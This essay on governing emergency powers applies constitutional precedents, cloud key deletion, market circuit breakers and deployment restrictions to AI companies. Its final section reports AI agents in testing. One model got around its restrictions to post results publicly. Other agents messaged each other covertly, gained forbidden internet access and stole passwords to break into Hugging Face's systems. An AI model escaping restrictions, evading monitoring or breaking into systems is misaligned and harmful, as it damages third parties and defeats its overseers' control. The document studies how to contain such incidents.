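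Acting first can do less harm than asking first. In the earlier invented example, a one-day hold does less harm than waiting a day without protection.

The committee has a real choice only if someone can still undo the action. At the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and trusted Congress to approve afterwards. If Congress had refused, the army could have released its prisoners but could not have reversed any executions. Similarly, if an engineer has erased the only copy of a model, the committee can excuse or punish the engineer but can't restore the model. It may approve the deletion simply because refusing would change nothing.

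The threat of punishment might still prevent some careless deletions. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) reports that the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested that officials in an extreme emergency should openly break the law and risk liability unless citizens ratify their actions. But an engineer with ten minutes to stop a theft might do nothing under this rule, and the threat wouldn't deter a frightened engineer who felt certain of being right. Ratification therefore suits isolating a model, halting a training run or suspending an executive, but not deleting the last copy of a model.

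### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote *The Emergency Constitution* in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He expected more attacks that would cause panic without threatening the survival of the state, and he feared that politicians would use each panic to restrict freedom permanently.

His solution was to let the government detain suspects without the usual evidence, but only for a short time. The executive could act alone for one week, or up to two if the legislature wasn't sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature extended it, and the majority required would rise over time. The last two columns show his percentages as votes on a company board.

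| Period | Support needed | Board of seven | Board of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 4 | 3 |
| Next two months | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Next two months | 70% | 5 | 4 |
| Each later extension | 80% | 6 | 4 |

Under Ackerman's schedule, an emergency would reach the 80 percent step after six or seven months. He wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details", and a company would probably space the steps days or weeks apart. On a small board, some steps would require the same number of votes, as happens with other supermajority rules.

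Ackerman expected the first extension to pass almost regardless of its merits. Later, legislators who had already voted for the emergency could oppose another extension without looking weak on terrorism. A government that would soon need its opponents' votes would also have reason to use its powers with restraint.

A government using emergency powers would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees complete and immediate access to government documents. An AI company could do something similar by sending the raw logs to the directors who most doubt the emergency, instead of a summary from the executive who declared it.

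South Africa has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it by up to three months with a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 percent. Ackerman noted that one party, the African National Congress, held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to pass every extension alone. A supermajority rule would have the same weakness at a company whose board is full of the chief executive's allies.

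### Whether fear leads governments astray

Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take a much kinder view of decisions made in emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they accept that officials panic, but they found little evidence that laws or institutions can control it. Frightened people would have to apply the rules meant to restrain them.

Fear may also improve decisions. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule argue that it is just as likely to make people notice a danger they had ignored as to make them exaggerate one. Before September 11, airline security was based on the assumption that hijackers wouldn't kill themselves and couldn't fly the plane. People who wanted stricter security afterwards may simply have been responding to new information. Emergencies can also dislodge bad arrangements. Posner and Vermeule credit the Civil War with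 the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with Social Security.

Posner and Vermeule also point out that checks slow the government down when it most needs speed. Judges usually know less about a threat than the executive does. Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argues that courts are even less able than usual to correct political failures during an emergency.

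They mainly argue against strict enforcement by judges, whom Ackerman doesn't trust to control a panic either. His best evidence is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans with the support of Hugo Black, a justice famous for defending civil liberties. Congress didn't compensate the survivors until 1988, when it gave them $20,000 each. The case shows that fear can contribute to a terrible decision and that good judges may let it stand. But we can't infer from one notorious case how often governments overreact to a danger or underestimate it.

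The best evidence on the other side is about legislatures. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examined three laws that followed terrorist attacks and found that each government got substantially less than it had requested:

- Three days after September 11, Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them. The White House had wanted authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression.
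- Six weeks after the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act. The administration had asked to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, but Congress allowed seven days, with review.
- After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government tried to raise the limit on detaining terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90. Parliament settled on 28.

Vermeule's explanation is that urgency also weakens the executive. President Bush's negotiators objected to expiry dates in the Patriot Act, so the Senate leader Tom Daschle asked whether the president would veto the bill over them. They admitted that he wouldn't, because he couldn't accept the delay.

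These cases undermine the idea that frightened legislators approve whatever they are asked for, but they don't show that the results were right. Governments may ask for more than they expect to get, as Vermeule concedes, and the British limit still doubled. In all three cases, the executive also needed someone else's consent, which is what Ackerman wants to require.

The expiry dates had mixed results. Many of the Patriot Act's more controversial powers were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but after some short extensions Congress made most of them permanent. This may be because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, or because legislators, once calmer, decided that these powers worked.

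Nobody has tested Ackerman's full scheme, though he offers some evidence that enough legislators would eventually vote no. If all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, 88 can block a measure that needs 80 percent. In the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, 115 members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, on at least 80 percent of fifteen selected votes. This evidence is only suggestive, since members may vote differently when deciding whether to end an emergency.

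For an AI company, Posner and Vermeule's doubts are another reason to have somebody outside the incident team ratify what it did.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:23 p.m. on December 3, 2024, according to Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency. Yoon cited "anti-state forces", but International IDEA's *Parliament swiftly overturns president's martial law decree* (2024) reports that analysts saw the declaration as a reaction to parliament's refusal to pass his budgets.

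Yoon's government sent more than 1,700 troops to the National Assembly and Election Commission offices. Staff blocked the Assembly's doors with boxes, tables and chairs as soldiers broke windows to get in, according to To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law*. Inside, members shouted at the speaker, Woo Won-shik, to hurry, but he urged patience.

At 1:01 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The soldiers soon began to leave. Yoon announced at 4:27 a.m. that he would comply, and the cabinet formally lifted martial law three minutes later.

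The Assembly could act this quickly partly because its task was simple. The Korea Times (2025) explains that Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all members demands it. The members didn't have to prove that Yoon had broken the law, and he had no veto. According to Improve the News' *South Korea's 2024 Martial Law Crisis*, the president also can't suspend the Assembly, and the authorities can arrest only those members they catch committing a crime. The opposition controlled the Assembly, so it had both the motive and the votes to end martial law.

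The motion still came fairly close to failing. It needed 151 of the 300 members, so troops could have defeated it by keeping 40 of those 190 out of the chamber. Martial law would have continued, because the South Korean rule requires a vote to end an emergency instead of a vote to prolong it. That gives a president a strong reason to obstruct the vote. When the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85 on December 14, it accused him of using soldiers and police to obstruct it, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

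If martial law had lapsed automatically without the Assembly's approval, keeping members out would have achieved nothing legally. Yoon might have ignored the deadline, but the soldiers would have known that their orders had expired. A chief executive with emergency powers can obstruct a board without soldiers, perhaps just by postponing a meeting or delaying a report, so the powers should end if the board fails to meet.

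### American emergencies that never end

The text of the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 appears strict. The president must publish a declaration and name the legal powers the government will use, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Each house of Congress is also supposed to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency.

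In practice, presidents renew emergencies for decades. President Carter declared one in 1979 to block Iranian government property. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its renewal in November 2025. The emergency declared after September 11 also remains in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress has ended only one emergency this way, the one for COVID-19, with a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border,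 and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Ackerman found that, as of 2004, neither house had ever met to hold one of the six-monthly reviews.

Even the automatic expiry is unreliable. The Brennan Center notes that a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president renewed it late, yet presidents have kept renewing it. Another emergency, which protected Russian money connected with uranium from nuclear weapons, expired in 2013, but by then a newer emergency already covered the same property.

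Most of the old emergencies are sanctions programmes. A 1977 law lets presidents freeze foreign property only after declaring an emergency, so they declare one whenever they want new sanctions. Congress would probably have approved many of these sanctions anyway. The long list of emergencies is therefore weak evidence of panic, but it shows how an exception can become the normal procedure when it is easier to use.

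Presidents' use of emergency declarations has since spread beyond sanctions. Before 2019, presidents had declared only five emergencies outside the sanctions law, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). In 2019, Trump declared one to pay for a border wall. The Spokesman-Review reported that presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term from 1981 to early 2025. Trump declared ten in 2025.

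*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) discusses the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. The declaration cited an energy shortage, but the administration was also trying to block wind projects. It used the emergency to keep coal plants open and reduce environmental reviews, and in January 2026 Trump extended it for another year without further explanation. Diamond works for an environmental law centre that opposes such uses of emergency powers, but the claimed shortage is still hard to reconcile with the attempts to block wind projects.

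Courts can only partly check emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the emergency law he relied on didn't authorise them. But judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, and some laws require only a declaration of emergency.

### Keeping the exception exceptional

These systems differ most in what happens when the legislature does nothing.

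| System | If the legislature does nothing | Votes the legislature needs |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Martial law continues | A majority of all members to end it |
| United States | The emergency continues if the president renews it each year | In practice, two-thirds of both houses to end it |
| South Africa | The emergency lapses after at most 21 days | A simple majority to extend it at first, then 60% |
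| Ackerman's proposal | The emergency lapses after a week or two | A simple majority to extend it, rising to 80% |

The American record is a strong argument against letting the person who declares an emergency also prolong it. The Roman Republic went further and didn't let the person who declared an emergency use the emergency powers. Its two chief magistrates, the consuls, could appoint a dictator but couldn't choose themselves, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries and none overstayed. At an AI company, the chief executive could declare an emergency, but only the board should be able to extend it.

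The trigger also has to be something other people can check. Ackerman rejected the looser test of "clear and present danger" and insisted on an actual attack, because security services always report serious threats and keep the evidence secret. AI companies can't copy this rule exactly, since the first successful escape of a dangerous model might already be irreversible. They could instead use an event that comes before the harm and leaves a record, such as an attempt to copy weights. If the trigger were a "serious safety concern", a reviewer would find it much harder to dispute.

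A narrow definition of an emergency will miss some new kinds of danger. Staff should still be able to isolate a model on weaker evidence, but with a shorter deadline for approval, perhaps 24 hours instead of 72. Canada's Emergencies Act varies its deadlines in a similar way. Parliament must renew an emergency over terrorism every 30 days, but a war emergency every 120 days.

Emergency powers that lapse automatically need more care at a company than in a constitution. If the power lets someone skip a safeguard, such as by releasing a model before its tests are complete, its lapse restores the safeguard. If the power is a hold on a suspect model, only the authority of the person who ordered the hold should lapse. The hold itself should continue, as it would when a waiting period ends without a decision, so that a dangerous model doesn't return to service because a meeting was missed.

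A fixed final deadline is also risky. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it only once, by 60 days. Ackerman warned that ending an emergency on paper while the danger continues invites officials to break the law. He preferred to require a larger majority for each extension, which makes a long emergency difficult but not impossible. A company can issue emergency passwords that stop working when the emergency authority expires, which would enforce its deadlines better than the United States enforced its own in 2018.

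People will still be tempted to call something an emergency if the ordinary procedure is slow. The American judge Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", and an executive facing a product launch could easily find a reason to declare one. Ackerman's rule against repeat declarations would prevent people from letting an emergency expire and immediately declaring it again with fewer votes. If an emergency ended when its next extension needed 80 percent of the vote, a new declaration would also need 80 percent at first, and the requirement would fall only gradually over the following months. A company should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If they use it every month, either they are abusing it or the ordinary procedure is too slow for the company's work.

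## Staged execution

An emergency power is safest when everything its holder does can be undone. Most drastic actions have both reversible and irreversible effects, and a company can often separate the two by carrying out the action in stages.

### Putting the steps in order

Suppose an intruder has broken into an AI company's server, and a frightened manager wants to wipe it. Wiping it would cut off the intruder and remove any software they installed. It would also interrupt the server's normal work, destroy the record of what the intruder did and erase any data stored nowhere else. Only cutting off the intruder is urgent, and unplugging the network cable would do that.

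To split an irreversible act into stages, the company can list its effects, estimate how long each would take to undo, and look for a smaller action that produces each useful effect separately. It takes the protective steps that are easy to undo first. Before each later step, it runs a check, and a named person decides whether to go on.

| Step | Time needed to undo it | Check beforehand | Who decides |
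|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the server | Minutes | A credible alert | Any engineer on duty |
| Cancel the passwords stored on it | Hours | Which accounts the intruder could reach | The security lead |
| Copy the disk to isolated storage | Nothing to undo | The server is offline | The investigator |
| Erase the server | Impossible, apart from what the copy preserves | Someone has opened the copy and can read it | A manager who took no part in the earlier steps |

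Some steps are less reversible than they look. Switching the server off, unlike disconnecting it, would erase its working memory, which may be the only place the intruder's program exists. The company should therefore work out the order of the steps in advance, with help from people who know the system.

Naming who decides on each step matters as much as the order of the steps. If each step automatically triggers the next, the company only delays wiping the server.

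### Recoverable deletion in the cloud

Cloud companies store encryption keys for their customers. Destroying a key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable, so a business could lose its records through one mistaken command. The three largest providers all give customers a period in which to reverse the decision.

| Provider | Shortest period | Longest period | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon) | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
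| Google Cloud | 24 hours | 120 days | 30 days |
| Microsoft | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |

As soon as a customer schedules a key's deletion, AWS puts the key into a "pending deletion" state. Nobody can then use the key, but the customer can cancel the deletion until the waiting period ends. The customer can also set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use the key.

Besides providing time, this hold can reveal forgotten programs that still need the key, because they will fail while the key is recoverable. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key and watching the logs before scheduling its destruction. If a process that runs once a quarter may use the key, the customer should keep the key disabled until that process has run successfully. A standard 30-day wait could easily end before the process runs.

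According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, customers set the waiting period before a key is destroyed when they create the key and can't change it later, so an administrator can't shorten it in a panic. The minimum is 24 hours, or zero for import-only keys, presumably because the customer may have another copy. If someone cancels the destruction, the key comes back disabled, and enabling it is a separate decision.

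Microsoft separates deleting a key from purging it. Deletion makes the key inaccessible but recoverable, while purging destroys it permanently. A customer can give the two permissions to different people, so that a single rogue employee can't permanently destroy a key. By default, though, someone with the purge permission can purge a deleted key immediately. The recovery period becomes a guaranteed wait only if the customer turns on "purge protection", which Microsoft designed so that nobody, including Microsoft, can override it. This protects very well against panicked decisions, but it would be a problem for a customer with an urgent and legitimate reason to destroy a key.

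Alerts make these periods more useful, because without one a 30-day wait helps only if somebody happens to notice the pending action. Google Cloud, for example, can notify on-call staff when somebody schedules the destruction of a stored secret, such as a password, so that they can investigate and restore the secret if necessary.

Copies of a key may survive after the waiting period ends. Google needs up to 45 more days to clear a destroyed key from all its systems, and AWS warns that backups of one type of key store may still contain the key. An AI company that encrypted a model's weights could likewise disable the key, wait, and then destroy it, but it would also have to track down the backups.

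### Slow changes and quick pauses on blockchains

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. A bad change to such a program can let thieves take customers' money, which usually can't be recovered. Several of these services therefore make changes slowly but let a small group stop things quickly.

Compound, a lending service, takes at least a week to change anything. A proposal goes through a two-day review and three days of voting, then waits two more days in a "timelock", a program that delays approved changes. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. A separate "Pause Guardian" can immediately disable four functions, including new loans, but it can't turn them back on or stop users from withdrawing funds or repaying loans.

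Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards, deployed a new pause mechanism in 2026. Each committee can pause the programs assigned to it for a fixed period, initially 21 days. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* proposal bases this period on the time needed to vote on a change and put it into effect. A vote takes five days, a second vote takes five more if too few people take part in the first, and an approved change then waits at least four days. The proposal adds seven days to that 14-day total for analysis and preparation. An AI company could calculate the length of a hold in the same way, from the time its reviewers and directors need.

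A committee that pauses a program loses its power over that program until a full vote restores it, so it can't extend the pause by repeating it. Each committee must also send a periodic test signal, initially at least once a year, or lose its authority, according to Lido's documentation. The test should reveal, before an emergency, whether a committee's members have left or lost their passwords. But nobody used Lido's previous pause mechanism in its three years, so there is little evidence of how well the committees would judge a real alarm.

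People can also weaken a delay. Sky, another lending service, delays changes so that users have time to respond, according to its *Security Mechanisms*. ChainSecurity, a firm that audits such programs, notes that Sky also has predefined emergency actions that skip the delay. Writing these actions in advance is sensible because people can check them calmly. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) is more worrying because it proposed cutting the delay itself from 30 hours to 18, alongside several urgent financial changes.

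### CrowdStrike's faulty update

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows machines without trying it on a small group first. Machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

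Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but it didn't repair the others, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing those by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by July 29, ten days after the file went out. So a sender may be able to reverse a step in minutes while the people it affects need days to recover.

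The file required the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position. Four earlier files had worked, partly because they also accepted anything in that position, and CrowdStrike took their success as evidence that the new one was safe.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files skipped these stages, presumably because the company used them to respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but a mistake in them could do just as much damage.

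After the crash, CrowdStrike added stages for these files too. A new file goes first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to successively larger groups. The company waits after each stage to collect data on how the machines are running, and withdraws the file if there are problems. Customers can now choose when and where to install the files.

If the canary group had been one in a thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Detecting rarer faults requires larger test groups. A company needs to test about 3,000 machines to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a thousand.

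Staging also means that the last group waits longest for protection against a new attack. An AI company would face this tradeoff if it discovered a dangerous use of its model and wrote an emergency filter. Sending the filter to 1 percent of users for the first ten minutes would probably catch a fault that blocked every answer, and would barely delay protection.

### Why traders rush toward a circuit breaker

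Staged execution can backfire when people anticipate the next stage. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a large fall in prices so that investors can calm down and gather information. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of 1987. China tried a version with much tighter limits in January 2016.

| What happens | United States (fall in the S&P 500 index) | China, January 2016 (rise or fall in the CSI 300 index) |
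|---|---|---|
| First 15-minute halt | 7% | 5% |
| Second 15-minute halt | 13% | – |
| Trading ends for the day | 20% | 7% |

The American stock market's circuit breaker tripped once between 1988 and the beginning of 2020, then four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The market has never reached the second or third limit.

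China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timings in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On January 4, the index hit the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. It reached 7 percent at 1:33, which closed the market. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker from January 8.

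The usual explanation is the "magnet effect". Investors who fear that a halt will trap them with falling shares sell while they still can, which pushes prices toward the limit. The two-point gap between China's limits would have made this worse, because anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt knew they might have only minutes to do it.

The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Jian and colleagues found that as the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely and demand for immediate trades rose. They found no such link between jumps and distance to the limit in a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one. But the general downward trend and ordinary volatility didn't increase near the limit.

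Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of individual Chinese shares and found that prices tended to fall further near the limits. The effect was larger for the all-day closure than for the 15-minute halt, which is consistent with investors fearing being trapped. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two limits. All these results remain quite uncertain despite the millions of observations, because they come from only two dramatic days.

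Evidence from American markets is similar. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the prospect of a halt makes investors less willing to hold shares. It also examines trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the level that triggers a halt, although bad news could cause some of that increase without a circuit breaker.

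Chen recommends setting limits well outside a market's normal fluctuations and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on prices alone. There were no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020, so the American market might have kept functioning without the trading halts.

An AI company could cause a similar rush. If customers learn that one more incident will close a service, they may send as many requests as they can before then. A product team that expects a freeze may hurry out an unfinished release. The company can reduce these incentives by leaving a wide gap between stages and by making a halt less disruptive for the people it affects. Compound limits disruption by always letting users withdraw their money, and an AI company could promise that customers can still retrieve their files during a halt.

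### Restricting a deployed model

An AI company has many options short of shutting a model down. An early attempt to organise them came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They divided the restrictions into five groups:

| What the company restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers |
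| Frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Abilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from training the model further |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Availability (shutdown) | Withdraw the model, switch off its hardware, or destroy it |

The groups run roughly from mild to severe, but O'Brien and colleagues intended them as a toolbox of measures that companies could combine. Serving only approved customers, for example, can be much harsher than blocking web browsing. The shutdown group covers withdrawing a model and destroying it, which need different rules because only withdrawal is reversible. None of these restrictions works well on a model with public weights, because other people can run it themselves.

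In one hypothetical case, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and criminals use the extra capacity to run AI agents that steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except certain critical customers, such as emergency services. It can exempt them only because it had approved a list of these customers before the incident. The company then spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

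A full shutdown can cause deaths if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and critical customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses relied on either. Companies may be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use.

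Whether a partial restriction is better than a full hold depends on how much harm it lets through. In the earlier invented example, the chance of real danger was 0.3, a real danger did 20 units of harm per day, and a full hold itself caused a loss of 2 units per day. A narrower restriction might itself cause a loss of only 0.5 units per day but stop four-fifths of the harm. Its expected daily loss would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 units, slightly less than that of the full hold. If the danger does 50 units of harm per day, its expected loss rises to 3.5 units, and the full hold is clearly better.

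AI companies have since adopted similar measures, though not necessarily because of this paper. Examples include the temporary restrictions in version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy and OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs.

One forum proposal covers any change that would make later correction impossible or impractical. Staff would have to wait, get approval from two people, and guarantee that they could reverse the change for a set period. The proposal is untested, but it usefully requires staff to rehearse the reversal. Restoring last month's version of a system may no longer work once a dozen other programs depend on the new one.

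### When a partial step makes things worse

Starting with the mildest restriction can be a mistake. In another case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a powerful model's leaked weights to write prompts that get past a different company's safety filters. That company's model starts giving out dangerous biological information, and the engineers can't repair the filters fast enough. The company considers serving only approved customers but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone at once.

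A company should start with the mildest step that contains the danger, even if that means withdrawing the whole service in the first minute. Withdrawal skips several milder restrictions, but it is reversible because the company can restore the service after fixing the problem. The company can still wait before doing anything permanent.

Partial steps can also warn an adversary. O'Brien and colleagues note that computer security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who they are, what they want and how to keep them out. Blocking one stolen password could prompt the intruder to switch to another that the team hasn't found. If the criminals in the numerical example adapted so that the narrower restriction stopped only a fifth of the harm, the expected daily loss would be 5.3, only slightly less than the 6 expected from doing nothing.

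When an adversary may be watching, the company should consider how visible each step is, as well as how reversible it is. Staff can quietly copy the logs and prepare new passwords, then take all the protective steps at once. A board that suspends a chief executive before deciding whether to dismiss them would need to cut off their computer access at the same time. Quiet preparation is too risky if the harm is both imminent and permanent, as when a model's weights are being copied out of the company's systems. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions for cases where people would respond too slowly.

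A partial step can also reduce the pressure to fix the whole problem. If a new filter catches most of the dangerous answers, managers may put off finding out why the model gives them, and the remaining harm continues. Each step should therefore set a deadline for the named decider to go further, extend the restriction or lift it.

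## Halting training or deployment

AI companies use halts more than any other reversible hold. OpenAI halted some of its own work at least four times in 2026 and published accounts of what had gone wrong. Those accounts let readers compare how fast the company stopped with what it required before restarting.

### Training, testing, internal use and public service

A company can halt several activities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research (including training and testing), internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by the public), and describes different protections for each.

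Training can be dangerous because much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools that run code. The model is taking actions before any customer sees it. Tests carry the same risk, and OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during tests. Stopping only training runs would have left that danger in place.

| Activity halted | Danger that stops | Danger that continues | Who loses most |
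|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model misbehaves while practising, or becomes more capable | Existing models remain in use | The company and its researchers |
| Testing | A model escapes while attempting dangerous tasks | The company knows less about what the model can do | Safety researchers |
| Internal use | A model misuses staff members' access to company systems | Customers still use the company's public models | Staff who work with the model |
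| Public service | Customers misuse the model, or it harms them | Research continues out of public view | Customers |

OpenAI's written triggers also distinguish between release and development. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, bars the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. A board committee oversees senior leaders' decisions under the policy.

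### A halt to internal use

The least publicised halt involved an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its monitored use by a limited group of staff. In one test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only in the company's internal chat. After about an hour of trying, the model got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website.

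OpenAI quickly closed the post, but people competing on the same problem had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A halt prevents further leaks but can't undo earlier ones.

After several incidents like this, OpenAI paused staff access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sessions instead of individual actions. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

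That was a sensible way to restart, though the evidence was fairly thin. OpenAI concedes that a replayed model may not attempt the same bad action again, so its absence from a replay could be partly luck. Tests built from known failures may also miss new failures, which is a good reason to restore access to a few people first.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Letting one person reverse the halt seems right for a small interruption, since staff would soon resent having to convene a committee after every false alarm. But that person also wants the work finished, so somebody else should check a sample of the resumed sessions.

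### July: restarting before anyone understood the problem

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline for the July break-in. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in many of the runs, from each other.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access |
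| July 4 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service |
| July 5 | Staff open a security incident and begin closing the gaps they know about |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| July 10–12 | Agents obtain Hugging Face passwords and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
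| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI missed an early chance to stop the agents. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of it more than five weeks earlier. The security team blocked one known route to wider access, removed exposed login credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents found another way out on the day the rebuilt service was ready.

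A longer halt would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate why the agents were overloading the service. A better condition for restarting would have been a written explanation of the cause, sent to every team that had worked with the models, with a request for any observations that didn't fit it. The May observations might then have reached the people making the decision.

After July 19, OpenAI took much broader action, stopping its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This must have interrupted a lot of harmless work. OpenAI then restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and reviewed each job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

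A broad halt followed by a piecemeal restart is useful when nobody yet knows how far an incident extends. Engineers can stop many jobs at once and work out afterward which are dangerous, when a slow answer wastes computing time but doesn't prolong a break-in. OpenAI also prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the more secure systems, so that the halt would not delay the research needed to end the halt.

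OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors existed in July but were not running on these tests. The estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, staff could have spent an hour checking the alert and stopped the agents well before the break-in.

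### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had already committed in writing to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. In hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Some AI safety experts thought the July models might already have reached that level.

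On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily informed the White House. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Many other jobs involving Astra or hacking also remained paused until they could meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

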